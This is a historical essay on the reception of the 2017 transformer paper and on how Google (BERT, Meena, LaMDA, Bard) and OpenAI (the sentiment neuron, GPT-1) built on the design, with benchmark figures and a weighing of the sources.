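Google announced the transformer to the public on 31 August 2017, in the blog post by Uszkoreit. Its full title called the design "A Novel Neural Network Architecture for Language Understanding". Uszkoreit used "language understanding" for a group of tasks such as language modelling, translation and question answering, but he gave results only for translation and parsing. In the list of Google Research's *2017 blog posts* (2017), Google's staff labelled the post as machine intelligence, machine translation, natural language processing and product.

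Uszkoreit stressed that training was faster "by up to an order of magnitude". He ended on a broader subject than the reviewers had, writing that the team was "very excited about the future potential" of the design and had already begun to apply it to other problems, including ones with images and video. He invited readers to download Tensor2Tensor, Google's free software library, and train their own transformers with a few commands. The invitation suggests that Google did not regard the design as a decisive secret, although the company published much of its research at the time and was not treating this design differently.

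The post also hinted that the transformer could do more than ordinary translation. In French, the word for "it" depends on the gender of the noun it replaces, and Uszkoreit showed two sentences, one in which "it" meant an animal and one in which it meant a street. The transformer translated both correctly, and Google's translation service at the time did not. *Tensor2Tensor Transformers*, a set of undated slides by his co-author Kaiser, gave more such pairs, including "The cow ate the hay because it was delicious" and the same sentence ending in "hungry". Google's service used the pronoun for the cow both times, while the transformer used the pronoun for the hay in the "delicious" sentence and the pronoun for the cow in the "hungry" one.

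Grammar alone cannot settle which pronoun is right here. A system has to have learned from its training sentences that hay is more likely than a cow to be called delicious in such a context. A reader could have seen these examples as an early but weak sign of general language ability. The evidence was weak because Kaiser showed a handful of selected sentences without a score on a full test, and a network can get such sentences right through simple word associations.

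Kaiser also asked how much text a transformer might take in at once. Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer doesn't have to compress what it has read into one state. He estimated that ten years of text, at 20 million tokens a year, would occupy 800 megabytes and fit on a GPU. "Do we need compression?" he asked. "Do we want it?" His estimate covers only the storage of the tokens. Full self-attention over all 200 million would need $4 \times 10^{16}$ scores per head per layer, far beyond any machine of the time. Still, the slide suggests that at least one author had more ambitious ideas than any in the reviews.

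The main evidence for Vaswani and colleagues' published plans is the passage on future work at the end of the paper. Clark (2017) quoted it at length in *Import AI Issue 47*, eight days after the paper appeared. They planned to extend the transformer to "input and output modalities other than text" and to study restricted forms of attention, in which a position draws on only some of the others, so that the network could handle large inputs and outputs "such as images, audio and video". They also wanted to generate output less sequentially.

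With unrestricted attention, a 256 by 256 pixel image with one token per pixel would require 4.3 billion scores per head. On another slide, about a network trained on eight tasks at once, Kaiser noted that "pure attention doesn't work" for images and that the team had kept convolutions.

"Attention Is All You Need" predicted in its future-work passage that the transformer would be useful for many kinds of data, which was fairly bold for a paper with two translation benchmarks. The passage contains nothing about much larger models or pretraining on unlabelled text. A reader who took it completely seriously would have expected a general-purpose component, but would have had no particular reason to expect a bigger version to acquire new abilities.

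The authors did not always mention even the broader plan. Illia Polosukhin, who had left Google by then, presented "Attention Is All You Need" at the AI Ukraine conference in October 2017. His slides covered the problems of recurrent networks, then the architecture, the results and the parsing test, and ended with questions. He called translation a recent example of "a large win" for recurrent networks, and most of the talk was about how to improve on it.

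### Newsletters, magazines and forums

Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, covered the paper in *Import AI*, his weekly newsletter for people following the field, under the heading "Pay attention to Google's new attention paper". He reported the translation result and predicted that such research would create "generic neural network building blocks" for use in larger, composite models. The forecast was good by the standards of June 2017 but modest, since Clark saw the transformer as a part that engineers would plug into something else.

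Clark made a larger prediction in the same issue when discussing another Google paper, about a network trained on several tasks at once. He expected people to "gather huge datasets" and train single models with a broad range of abilities. He covered the two papers as separate items, although according to Kaiser the multi-task network's decoder was a transformer. Clark saw a likeness between the two lines of work and told readers to "watch for collisions", but he didn't suggest that the transformer alone, made larger and trained on more text, might become such a broad model.

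The trade magazine Computer Vision News chose the transformer for its July 2017 research review, *Understanding Google's Transformer*, although its readers worked on images. The reviewer explained the basics of recurrent networks for people with no background and reported that the transformer had achieved the best translation results to date after 12 hours of training. The reviewer also confused the transformer with the Tensor2Tensor library, and wrote that Google had trained it on "completely unrelated datasets" and succeeded on all of them. Google had published no claim that strong about the transformer alone. The review therefore exaggerated the design's generality, though later events made the claim look prescient.

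Years later, Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication, summarized what it called the first thread about the paper on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. It said most commenters were interested or admiring, some did not understand the work, and others expected it to be out of date within months. That expectation was understandable, because architectures had been replacing one another quickly. The convolutional translation system that the transformer overtook had itself been new that spring.

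One commenter in that thread asked what the transformer could do for capsule networks, a new design for recognising images from the well-known researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two co-authors. Capsules were the more fashionable subject by the autumn. In November, The Morning Paper's *Dynamic routing between capsules* (2017) opened with three pieces of research that had recently caused excitement: capsules, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, and a theory of why deep networks learn. The transformer was five months old by then and no longer news, but its absence from the list also shows that a reader following the excitement would have been reading about other work.

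By 2018 the trade press was describing the transformer as a known improvement to translation. Packt Hub, a programming-book publisher's news site, introduced it as a network that trained faster and translated better than recurrent ones. Its writer dated the release to August 2017, the month of Google's blog post about the design, which suggests that some practitioners first heard of it from that post rather than from the paper.

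### DeepL's comparison

DeepL, a German competitor of Google, launched a translation service in late summer 2017 and compared it with Google's research. In its press release, which insideHPC ran as *German Tech Company DeepL Launches DeepL Translator* (2017), DeepL said the previous record on the English–German test was 28.4 BLEU and its own system reached 31.1. On English–French it claimed 44.7, more than three points above the old record. The 28.4 is the big transformer's score, but DeepL credited it only to Google's research department and never named the design.

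The comparison is poor evidence of which network was better. DeepL had over a billion translated texts from Linguee, its search engine for translations, while Vaswani and colleagues had used the 4.5 million sentence pairs of the standard German training set. Linguee gathered translations from the web, where the test sentences had been public since 2014, so DeepL's training data may have included some of those sentences. DeepL described its architecture only as a different arrangement of neurons.

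The press release is still useful as evidence of the paper's reception. Within about three months of the paper's appearance, a company with no reason to flatter Google was using the paper's score as the one to beat. DeepL's founder, Gereon Frahling, also made a broader claim than Google had made in its announcement. He said the company's networks had "developed a level of text understanding" that opened up possibilities beyond translation. This was marketing, and DeepL offered no test to support it, but it shows that the step from translation to understanding was imaginable in 2017.

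DeepL said its supercomputer in Iceland ran at 5.1 petaFLOPS, or $5.1 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second. At full speed, which no real training run achieves, that machine would need about 75 minutes for the $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations used to train the big transformer. A start-up could therefore have tried a far larger version straight away, but no one suggested doing so in the reactions from that year.

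### Ignored or welcomed?

Judging by these documents, the field welcomed the paper as a translation advance rather than ignoring it. One reviewer was rebuilding the model while others raced to do the same, a magazine explained it to image specialists within weeks, and a competitor advertised its own results against the paper's score. Several readers also expected the design to spread. Reviewer 1 expected it to spread through language processing, and Clark expected it to become a part in larger systems. "Attention Is All You Need" described plans to extend it to images, audio and video.

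The surviving reactions probably overstate the average interest in the paper, because people who found it dull mostly wrote nothing. Published reactions also leave out what people said in offices and private messages, where a bold guess is less risky. Even so, the enthusiasts were the people most likely to predict in writing that the transformer would lead to general language ability, and they wrote instead about faster training, better translations and a component that might be useful elsewhere.

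## What Google built with the transformer

According to Google's own papers and announcements, its researchers released code within a week of the transformer paper and went on to build much larger models. Search and Translate took two to three years to adopt the design in the forms that Google announced. Google did not offer the public a general text generator, a program that anyone can ask to write about almost anything, until March 2023. A popular version of the story nonetheless holds that Google invented the transformer and then neglected it. A Bloomberg opinion column from July 2023, which Advisor Perspectives republished, describes the design as staying "in relative hibernation for years" while other companies exploited it.

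| System | Date | Largest version, parameters | Purpose | What outsiders received at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer in Tensor2Tensor | June 2017 | 213 million | Translation, parsing | Code |
| Wikipedia generator | January 2018 | – | Writing articles from sources | Paper, with code to follow |
| BERT | October 2018 | 340 million | Classifying text, finding answers | Paper, code and trained models |
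| T5 | October 2019 | 11 billion | Tasks with text in and text out | Paper, code and trained models |
| Meena | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | Conversation | Paper and sample conversations |
| LaMDA | May 2021 | 137 billion | Conversation | Announcement, then a paper in January 2022 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | General language tasks | Paper |
| Bard | March 2023 | – | Conversation | Public chatbot |

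### Free code and generated Wikipedia articles

Google released the Tensor2Tensor library, which included the transformer, on 19 June 2017. In *Accelerating Deep Learning Research with the Tensor2Tensor Library*, Kaiser (2017) reported that a small transformer scored 24.9 BLEU on English–German translation after one day of training on a single GPU, compared with 24.6 for Google's 2016 system after a day on 96 GPUs. Newer GPUs may account for part of the difference in hardware, but anyone with one good GPU could now roughly match the score of the design behind Google's translation service.

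Kaiser also published the parsing score of 91.3 in that post, and wrote that adapting the transformer to the task had taken only a few days. Reviewer 1 may have learned from the post about a parsing result that is missing from the proceedings text.

In January 2018, Liu, Saleh and colleagues published *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*. They trained networks to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from its title, the sources it cites and web search results. Kaiser and Noam Shazeer, who had both co-written the transformer paper, were on the team. The training set had about 1.9 million articles. Because the sources for one article could run to millions of words, a simple word-matching method first picked out the most relevant paragraphs.

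The group's main change was to remove the encoder. Liu and colleagues joined the input $m$ and the output $y$ into a single sequence with a separator $\delta$ between them,

$$(m_1,\dots,m_n,\;\delta,\;y_1,\dots,y_k),$$

and trained a decoder on its own to predict each token of that sequence from the ones before it. If $w_1,\dots,w_N$ are the tokens of the joined sequence, the network learns the factors of

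$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

Liu and colleagues suspected that an encoder and a decoder working in the same language learn much of the same material twice. They removed the encoder and trained the decoder as a language model on a single sequence containing the sources, a separator and the article. This change nearly halves the number of parameters, and the network learns from predicting the sources as well as the article. To get an article, one supplies the sources and the separator and lets the model continue.

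They scored the output with ROUGE-L, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how much of the real article's wording appears in the generated one in the same order. With 500 tokens of source text, an LSTM network with attention scored 12.7 and a standard transformer 34.2. The gap is weak evidence about architecture, because the LSTM had two layers of 128 units and the transformer had the much larger base settings of the 2017 paper. The comparison among transformers is more informative. The encoder-decoder did best with 500 to 1,000 tokens of input and failed to learn with 2,000. The decoder alone kept improving up to 4,000 tokens, where the GPUs ran out of memory. At that length it predicted text better than the encoder-decoder, although its ROUGE-L score was slightly lower, at 33.6.

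The group then reduced the computation attention required. For 11,000 tokens, full attention needs 121 million scores per head. In some layers they restricted attention to blocks of 256 tokens, which cut this to about 2.8 million. In others they merged every three keys into one, and likewise the values, which left about 40 million scores but still connected distant parts of the text. With these changes and a bank of 256 small expert networks, the model's score rose to 38.8.

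Liu and colleagues also trained a version that received only a title. Given "Wings over Kansas", the name of a website about aviation, it wrote three articles, about a chart-topping album, a show with Mel Brooks as executive producer, and a feature film. All three were made up, in mostly fluent English with stretches of nonsense. The models also learned to write people's names in Hindi, Armenian and other scripts, often correctly, without anyone setting out to teach them. They probably learned this fairly directly from the training data, since Wikipedia articles commonly open with a name in its original script.

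By January 2018, two of the transformer paper's authors had helped build a transformer that wrote long passages on arbitrary subjects. This was a much stronger sign of general ability than the pronoun examples of 2017. Liu and colleagues nevertheless presented the model as a summarization method, called the full articles a preliminary result, and expected the biggest gains to come from choosing better source paragraphs and handling longer inputs. They did not propose training the same decoder on ordinary text and then adapting it to other tasks, as OpenAI did with its first GPT model a few months later.

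### How BERT learned to read

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Google's most influential transformer of the period. The model kept the encoder and dropped the decoder, so it could not generate text as the Wikipedia model did. Devlin, Chang and colleagues pretrained it on 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, going through the text about 40 times. Training the large version took four days on 64 TPU chips, which Google designs for neural networks.

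They wanted each word to draw on the words to its left and right. Ordinary next-word prediction doesn't allow this. If a network with several layers had to predict "store" in "the man went to the store and bought milk" while attention ran in both directions, the first layer would add information about "store" to the vector for "bought". The second layer could then pass that information back to the position of "store", and the network could give the right answer without learning anything about language.

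Devlin and colleagues avoided this by hiding words. They chose 15 percent of the tokens at random and trained the network to recover them from the rest. They replaced 80 percent of the chosen tokens with a special marker and 10 percent with random tokens, and left the other 10 percent unchanged. They didn't use the marker every time because it never occurs in real tasks. Since the network might have to predict any of the ordinary-looking words, it has to keep a useful representation of all of them. They also trained BERT to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text or came from somewhere else.

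Adapting the pretrained network to a new task required few new parameters and little training. A classifier that sorts texts into two classes, for example, multiplies a single vector of 1,024 numbers from the top of the network by a matrix with two rows, which adds 2,048 parameters to the existing 340 million. Training the whole network on labelled examples then took at most an hour on one Cloud TPU for any of the tasks in the paper.

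BERT set records on eleven benchmarks. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, it scored 80.5, compared with 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT. On SQuAD, where a system has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, an ensemble of BERT models scored 93.2, compared with 91.2 for people. The comparison with GPT was uneven because BERT had four times as much pretraining text and its large version was about three times the size. Devlin and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test, pretraining two smaller networks on the same data. One predicted hidden words from the text on both sides, while the other predicted each word from the text before it. Neither received BERT's training on pairs of passages.

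| Task | Both directions | Left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow logically from another? (MNLI) | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| Does a sentence contain the answer to a question? (QNLI) | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 92.6 | 92.1 |
| Where in the passage is the answer? (SQuAD) | 87.9 | 77.8 |

The gap on SQuAD is large because a left-to-right network has to predict whether a word begins the answer without using the words after it. Adding a two-way LSTM on top raised the score to 84.9, recovering most of the loss.

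The same property makes BERT a good fit for ranking and classification. A search engine has the complete query and the complete page and needs a single number for how well they match, so it has no need to hide the text to the right of a word. When a model writes text, the words to the right do not exist yet. A left-to-right model estimates the probability of each word given the ones before it, $p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$, so it can produce text by choosing a word, appending it and repeating. BERT instead estimates a hidden word from the words around it. One can put a marker at the end of a text and have BERT fill it, but its training included few words with no right-hand context. Each new word also changes the vectors of all the earlier ones, so BERT has to process the whole text again, whereas a left-to-right model can reuse its earlier work. Devlin and colleagues noted in passing that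 researchers called the left-context-only version a decoder because it could generate text, but they did not pursue it.

This was a sensible choice given the evidence in late 2018. Every benchmark in the paper tested reading, and two-way attention was better at it. A research group relying on those scores would have had no reason to suspect that the weaker design would later matter more.

The BERT paper also included a test of how model size affected performance after pretraining, which "Attention Is All You Need" did not. Devlin and colleagues varied the number and width of BERT's layers while keeping the pretraining procedure the same. On a task with only 3,600 labelled examples, recognising whether two sentences have the same meaning, accuracy rose from 79.8 percent with three layers to 87.8 percent with 24. Researchers already knew that bigger models helped when labelled data was plentiful.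 Devlin and colleagues believed they were the first to show convincingly that very large models also bring large gains on tasks with very little labelled data, given sufficient pretraining. This was direct evidence, sixteen months after the transformer paper, that enlarging a single network could make it better at many tasks.

Google released BERT's code and trained models for free in November 2018. In *Open Sourcing BERT*, Devlin and Chang (2018) wrote that anyone could now train a top question-answering system in about half an hour on one TPU. They described the transformer as the foundation of BERT's success and Google's chips as the "missing piece" that had let them experiment quickly.

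T5, which followed in October 2019, used both the encoder and the decoder again. Google trained it first to fill in missing stretches of text and then to handle every task, from translation to classification, by turning one text into another. It too was free to download. T5 could produce text, but Google offered it to programmers as a base for specific tasks, and people who couldn't program had no way to use it.

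### Search and Translate

In October 2019, a year after the BERT paper, Google announced that it was using BERT in Search. Google wrote in *Understanding searches better than ever before* that BERT would help rank the results for one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Google also used it in two dozen countries for featured snippets, the short extracts that appear above the ordinary results. In one example, the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa", the older system had missed the importance of "to" and returned pages for Americans travelling to Brazil.

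Google called the change its biggest improvement to Search in five years, but supported this with selected examples and no overall measurement. The examples included a failure, in which BERT's best guess for the state south of Nebraska was a community called "South Nebraska". Hardware may explain part of the year's delay. Some of the models were too demanding for Google's usual hardware, and the company used its latest TPUs to serve search results for the first time. A year is not long for a change to a product that handles billions of queries a day. Users would hardly have noticed the change, though, because they saw the same search page with somewhat better results.

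Google designed the transformer for translation, but three years after *Attention Is All You Need*, Google Translate used only the encoder half and still generated its output with a recurrent network. The clearest technical description is from June 2020, when Caswell and Liang (2020) wrote in *Recent Advances in Google Translate* that Google had replaced its 2016 system with models that combined a transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder. Later press accounts date the service's first use of transformers to 2018.

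Caswell and Liang gave two reasons for using a recurrent decoder. Google's experiments had suggested that most of the transformer's gain in quality came from its encoder, and that its decoder was not significantly better than a recurrent one. This agrees with the results Chen and colleagues got from hybrids in 2018. The recurrent decoder was also much faster when translating. At that stage the transformer's decoder can't work in parallel and has to compare each new token with all the previous ones, while a recurrent decoder only updates a state of fixed size.

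The new system raised BLEU by an average of 5 points across more than 100 languages, and by 7 points for the 50 languages with the least data. Human raters who compared old and new translations side by side confirmed the improvement. The transformer encoder accounted for only part of the gain. Google had also collected cleaner sentence pairs, trained one giant model on many languages together, and made extra training data by machine-translating text that existed in only one language. Caswell and Liang did not report how much each change contributed.

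The hybrid was good engineering for a service that translates short texts for huge numbers of people. It also shows that even specialists inside Google could reasonably regard the transformer as a better encoder rather than a replacement for everything else. They judged the transformer's decoder dispensable, although the Wikipedia project had used a decoder without an encoder to generate text.

### Meena, and why Google did not release it

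In January 2020 Google announced a chatbot called Meena. Google trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations, using 2,048 TPU cores for 30 days (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*). Meena used the Evolved Transformer, a variant that an automated search had found by trying many changes to the original. Meena had one encoder block to read the last seven turns of a conversation and 13 decoder blocks to write the reply. According to the announcement, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020), it was 1.7 times as big as GPT-2, OpenAI's largest model at the time, and had 8.5 times as much training data.

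To measure quality, the team asked paid raters whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, then averaged the two percentages. People scored 86%, because their replies nearly always make sense but are often vague. Meena scored 79%, and the best existing chatbots scored 56%. In a similar test, a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 35%, so low scores mean little.

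The measure did not score accuracy separately, though the team told raters to mark factually wrong replies as not making sense. The conversations lasted only 14 to 28 turns. About a third of those with the basic version of Meena became repetitive towards the end. In one, Meena repeatedly said it would love to go to Japan. Together, a rule that blocked repeated phrases and a better method of choosing replies raised the score from 72 to 79.

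More importantly, Adiwardana and colleagues found that the better a version of Meena predicted the next token, the more human-like raters judged it to be. Across versions that differed in size, design and length of training, the relationship was close to a straight line, with a squared correlation of 0.93. They concluded that a human-like chatbot "could be in sight" if prediction kept improving, and that training on more conversation could achieve this, though they added that the trend might not continue. Even so, almost three years before ChatGPT, Google researchers had said publicly that next-word prediction on more data might be enough for human-like conversation.

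Adiwardana and Luong wrote that safety and bias were a key focus, and that because of these difficulties they would not offer the public a demonstration of it for the time being. They had not decided whether to release the trained model to other researchers, but thought they might do so in the coming months. Google did publish a set of conversations, using an extra filter to remove replies that might be offensive.

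There is good reason to take the stated concern about safety seriously, because Meena had learned from social media and the team had to filter both the training text and the replies. The problem persisted in Meena's successor, LaMDA, which had about 50 times as many parameters and learned from 1.56 trillion words. *LaMDA* (2022) reported that making the model bigger improved its general quality but did less for safety and factual accuracy. To improve those, the developers had to train it further on human-labelled examples, and they let it consult outside sources of information. Google Research's announcement, *LaMDA* (2022), still described the company's work on measuring safety as "very early". Safety may not have been the only reason for holding Meena back, however. Google earns most of its money from search advertising, so it also had commercial reasons to be careful with a program that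 answers questions directly, and a research announcement would be unlikely to mention them.

PaLM, which Google described in April 2022, was about four times the size of LaMDA and could write, answer questions and produce computer code. Google again published a paper without releasing the model. In January 2023, more than a month after OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public, Google Research wrote in its review of 2022 that it had shown early versions of such capabilities "in research artifacts" and had helped to ship some of them in Google products.

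Google released Bard in March 2023, at first running on a smaller version of LaMDA. This was 38 months after Meena but less than four months after ChatGPT. The quick release after ChatGPT suggests that a lack of capable models had not been holding Google back. Its tolerance for risk had also changed. After ChatGPT appeared, a Google presentation included a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept in releasing AI. Still, Google may not have been able to launch an equally good chatbot in 2020, because Meena was far weaker than LaMDA and had no comparable training for safety or accuracy.

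Despite Google's late start, its Gemini 3 model outperformed all rivals in late 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. In August 2026, however, Google's models again trailed the best American models on intelligence and coding benchmarks.

### Patents and publication rules

Google filed provisional patent applications for the transformer around the time of the paper. A provisional application secures a filing date, but the applicant has to follow it with a full application within a year. Later accounts describe the purpose as defensive. A company with many patents can answer a rival's lawsuit with one of its own, so it benefits from holding a patent even if it never stops anyone from using the invention. Large technology companies file such applications routinely, so the filing is weak evidence that Google recognised the paper's importance. Google also released the code for free, which suggests that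 it did not.

Google changed its attitude to publishing only after ChatGPT came out. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that they would now share papers only after the work had gone into products. The *Washington Post* reported the new rule that May, and Slashdot (2023) published an extract. Under such a rule in 2017, the transformer paper would have had to wait until Google Translate or another product adopted the design, which could have taken a year or more.

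Publication rules became stricter at Google DeepMind, the laboratory formed in 2023 when Google merged its main AI groups. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a tougher review process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One of them said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now".

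That remark was made with hindsight. An embargo on strategic papers works only if someone recognises a paper as strategic, and in June 2017 this one reported a better way to translate German and French. If Google had applied the embargo anyway, rivals would have seen the paper six months later, in December 2017, and Google would have had to withhold the code as well.

Secrecy of this kind may also lead some researchers to leave a laboratory. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks where AI specialists work. Of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers thought the tighter rules might have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for people who want to publish. The departures coincided with the rules, but this does not show that the rules caused them, especially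 while competitors were recruiting so heavily.

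## What OpenAI built with the transformer

OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory founded as a non-profit in late 2015, was interested in next-token prediction before the transformer existed. It then used Google's design to train a series of language models, each at least ten times the size of the one before.

| System | Date | Parameters | Training text | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
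| Sentiment neuron (LSTM) | April 2017 | 86 million | 38 GB of product reviews, read once | about $2 \times 10^{19}$ |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | about 5 GB of books, read 100 times | $8.3 \times 10^{19}$ |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of web pages | not published |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |

The first compute figure is an estimate, which assumes six operations per parameter for each character of training text.

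### The sentiment neuron

Two months before the transformer paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) described an LSTM trained to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had led the 2014 work on encoder-decoder translation at Google. The LSTM had a single layer of 4,096 units and, by the count in Wolfram's *Sentiment Language Model Trained on Amazon Product Review Data*, 86 million parameters. Training on 82 million reviews took a month on four GPUs. The trained model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice between 2.2 equally likely characters.

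Radford and his co-authors then left the network unchanged, fed it sentences from film reviews, and trained a simple linear classifier on the 4,096 numbers in its final state. The classifier correctly judged whether a sentence was positive or negative 91.8 percent of the time. The previous record was 90.2 percent, from an ensemble of 30 models. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier equalled the old record with 232 labelled sentences, while earlier systems had used 6,920.

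Almost all the relevant information was in one unit. On longer film reviews, a simple threshold on that unit gave 92.3 percent accuracy, compared with 92.9 percent using all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive value, the network produced praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and when they fixed it at a negative value, it produced mostly complaints.

The network learned to track the sentiment of reviews without any sentiment labels, probably because knowing a reviewer's opinion makes the next characters easier to guess. The same reasoning suggests that a network predicting a wider range of text should benefit from a wider range of knowledge. Unlabeled text is also plentiful, while labels cost money. OpenAI concluded that training large next-step predictors on large amounts of data "may be a good approach". Sutskever later said that finding the data had been less difficult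 than seeing why anyone should train a network to predict the next token (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023).

The system also had limits. On 598,000 reviews of local businesses, a ten-thousandfold increase in labelled examples raised its accuracy by little more than one percentage point, leaving it slightly behind a classifier that only counted short phrases. It did badly at judging whether two image captions had similar meanings, because it had been trained only on product reviews. It also did poorly on long documents, and OpenAI suspected that the network had trouble retaining information over hundreds or thousands of characters.

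Radford and colleagues proposed to improve the architecture, make the model larger and train on more varied text. The transformer would suit that plan well because it connected distant words directly and trained in parallel. This gave OpenAI a reason to care about it that had nothing to do with translation. But the connection was not obvious to everyone who knew about both pieces of research. Jack Clark co-wrote OpenAI's announcement of the sentiment neuron in April, but he did not suggest training a transformer on the same kind of task when he covered the architecture in his newsletter in June.

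### GPT-1

Alec Radford, lead author on the sentiment neuron paper, began experimenting with the transformer in 2017, according to Neil in the *New Yorker*. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, presented the resulting model, GPT-1, in June 2018. It used only the transformer's decoder, a design they credited to Google's Wikipedia generator, which had appeared five months earlier. GPT-1 had 12 layers and could take in 512 tokens at a time.

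The network's training had two stages. In the first, pretraining, it learned to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. The group chose books because they contain long stretches of continuous text. Another available data set was about as large, but its sentences were shuffled, so a network could not have learned from it how one paragraph relates to the next.

In the second stage, fine-tuning, OpenAI trained the whole network further on labelled examples of one task. This added little more than one small matrix to the network, as with BERT a few months later. OpenAI also kept training the network to predict the next token, giving this objective half the weight of the main task.

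Radford and his co-authors rewrote every task as a single sequence. To test whether one sentence follows from another, they joined the two sentences with a separator. For a multiple-choice question, they appended each answer to the passage and the question, and compared the scores. This let one network handle tasks that had previously needed different designs.

GPT-1 set records on nine of twelve data sets. It chose the right ending for short stories 86.5 percent of the time, up from the previous record of 77.6, and answered 59.0 percent of questions from English exams for Chinese school pupils, up from 53.3. It scored below earlier models on two of the other data sets. On a small logical inference set of about 2,500 examples, it scored 56.0 percent, while an LSTM had scored 61.7. On the sentiment of film reviews, GPT-1, which was trained on novels, scored 91.3 percent. The record of 93.2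 was held by a successor to the sentiment neuron, an LSTM whose training text was better suited to the task.

Pretraining took a month on eight GPUs, compared with three and a half days on the same number for the big translation transformer. Many laboratories could still have run an experiment of this size. In its announcement, OpenAI reported that improvements in the language model also improved results on the other tasks, and it saw "significant room for improvement" from more compute and data.

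The announcement also reported that GPT-1 could do some tasks without fine-tuning, an early sign of what came next. It could classify film reviews with about 80 percent accuracy when OpenAI added the word "very" to the end of each review and checked whether the network gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability as the next word. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions answered this way also rose steadily during pretraining, though it remained worse than a simple word-matching method.

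### An LSTM in the transformer's place

In the GPT-1 paper, Radford and colleagues compared the transformer with an LSTM pretrained and fine-tuned in the same way, a comparison that Google's papers had left out. They also trained the transformer on each task without pretraining.

| Task | Transformer, pretrained | LSTM, pretrained | Transformer, not pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 45.4 | 30.3 | 18.9 |
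| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 91.3 | 90.5 | 84.0 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 82.3 | 83.2 | 79.4 |
| How similar are two sentences? (STS-B) | 82.0 | 71.8 | 30.9 |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 70.3 | 68.1 | 65.5 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 81.8 | 73.7 | 75.7 |
| Does a sentence contain the answer? (QNLI) | 88.1 | 81.1 | 71.2 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE, small data set) | 56.0 | 54.6 | 53.8 |
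| Average | 74.7 | 69.1 | 59.9 |

The average score fell by 5.6 points with the LSTM and by 14.8 points without pretraining. This is the earliest direct evidence that the transformer's design mattered for pretraining. The results also suggest that pretraining mattered more than the design, since a pretrained LSTM beat a transformer without pretraining on seven of the eight tasks. More than half of the LSTM's total deficit came from two tasks, grammar and sentence similarity.

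The comparison was uneven. The LSTM had one layer of 2,048 units and at most 34 million parameters outside the vocabulary, while the transformer had twelve layers and about 85 million. Some of the 5.6-point gap may therefore reflect size or depth. Radford and his co-authors tested each design at only one size, so they could not tell whether the gap would grow in larger models.

Still, the result favored the transformer, unlike most of the evidence published that spring. Tran and colleagues had found small LSTMs slightly better at predicting text, and Chen and colleagues had found recurrent decoders better at writing translations. A careful reader in June 2018 had reason to think the transformer was the better choice for pretraining, but only from one experiment with uneven results.

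### ELMo, ULMFiT and the origin of GPT-1

Two other groups had shown earlier in 2018 that pretraining worked with LSTMs. ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, used pretrained recurrent language models to supply extra inputs to a separate network for each task. For ULMFiT, Jeremy Howard of the teaching organisation fast.ai and Sebastian Ruder trained a single LSTM on general text, then on text similar to the task's, and finally on labelled examples. The method reduced errors by 18 to 24 percent on six text-classification tasks, according to 量子位's *The Origin of Large Language Models*. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google had already pretrained and fine-tuned LSTMs in 2015, on less text.

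Howard credits ULMFiT with a decisive part in GPT-1. He has written that Radford told him in 2018 that reading the paper was a big "omg" moment, and that Radford started work on GPT right away. In its announcement at the time, OpenAI described GPT-1 as following from the sentiment neuron, building on Dai and Le, and extending ULMFiT to a broader range of tasks by using a transformer. In 2023, Sutskever traced the path from the sentiment neuron to the transformer to GPT-1 without mentioning ULMFiT.

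These accounts can be reconciled. Radford was working with the transformer in 2017 and ULMFiT appeared in early 2018, so ULMFiT can't have started the whole project. But the sentiment neuron's classifier left the pretrained network unchanged, while ULMFiT and GPT-1 both fine-tuned all of it. Howard and Ruder's success could well have persuaded Radford to fine-tune the whole network too, and the five months before GPT-1 came out were enough for a month of pretraining. Both Howard and OpenAI have an interest in claiming credit, and Howard's report of a private conversation is hard to check.

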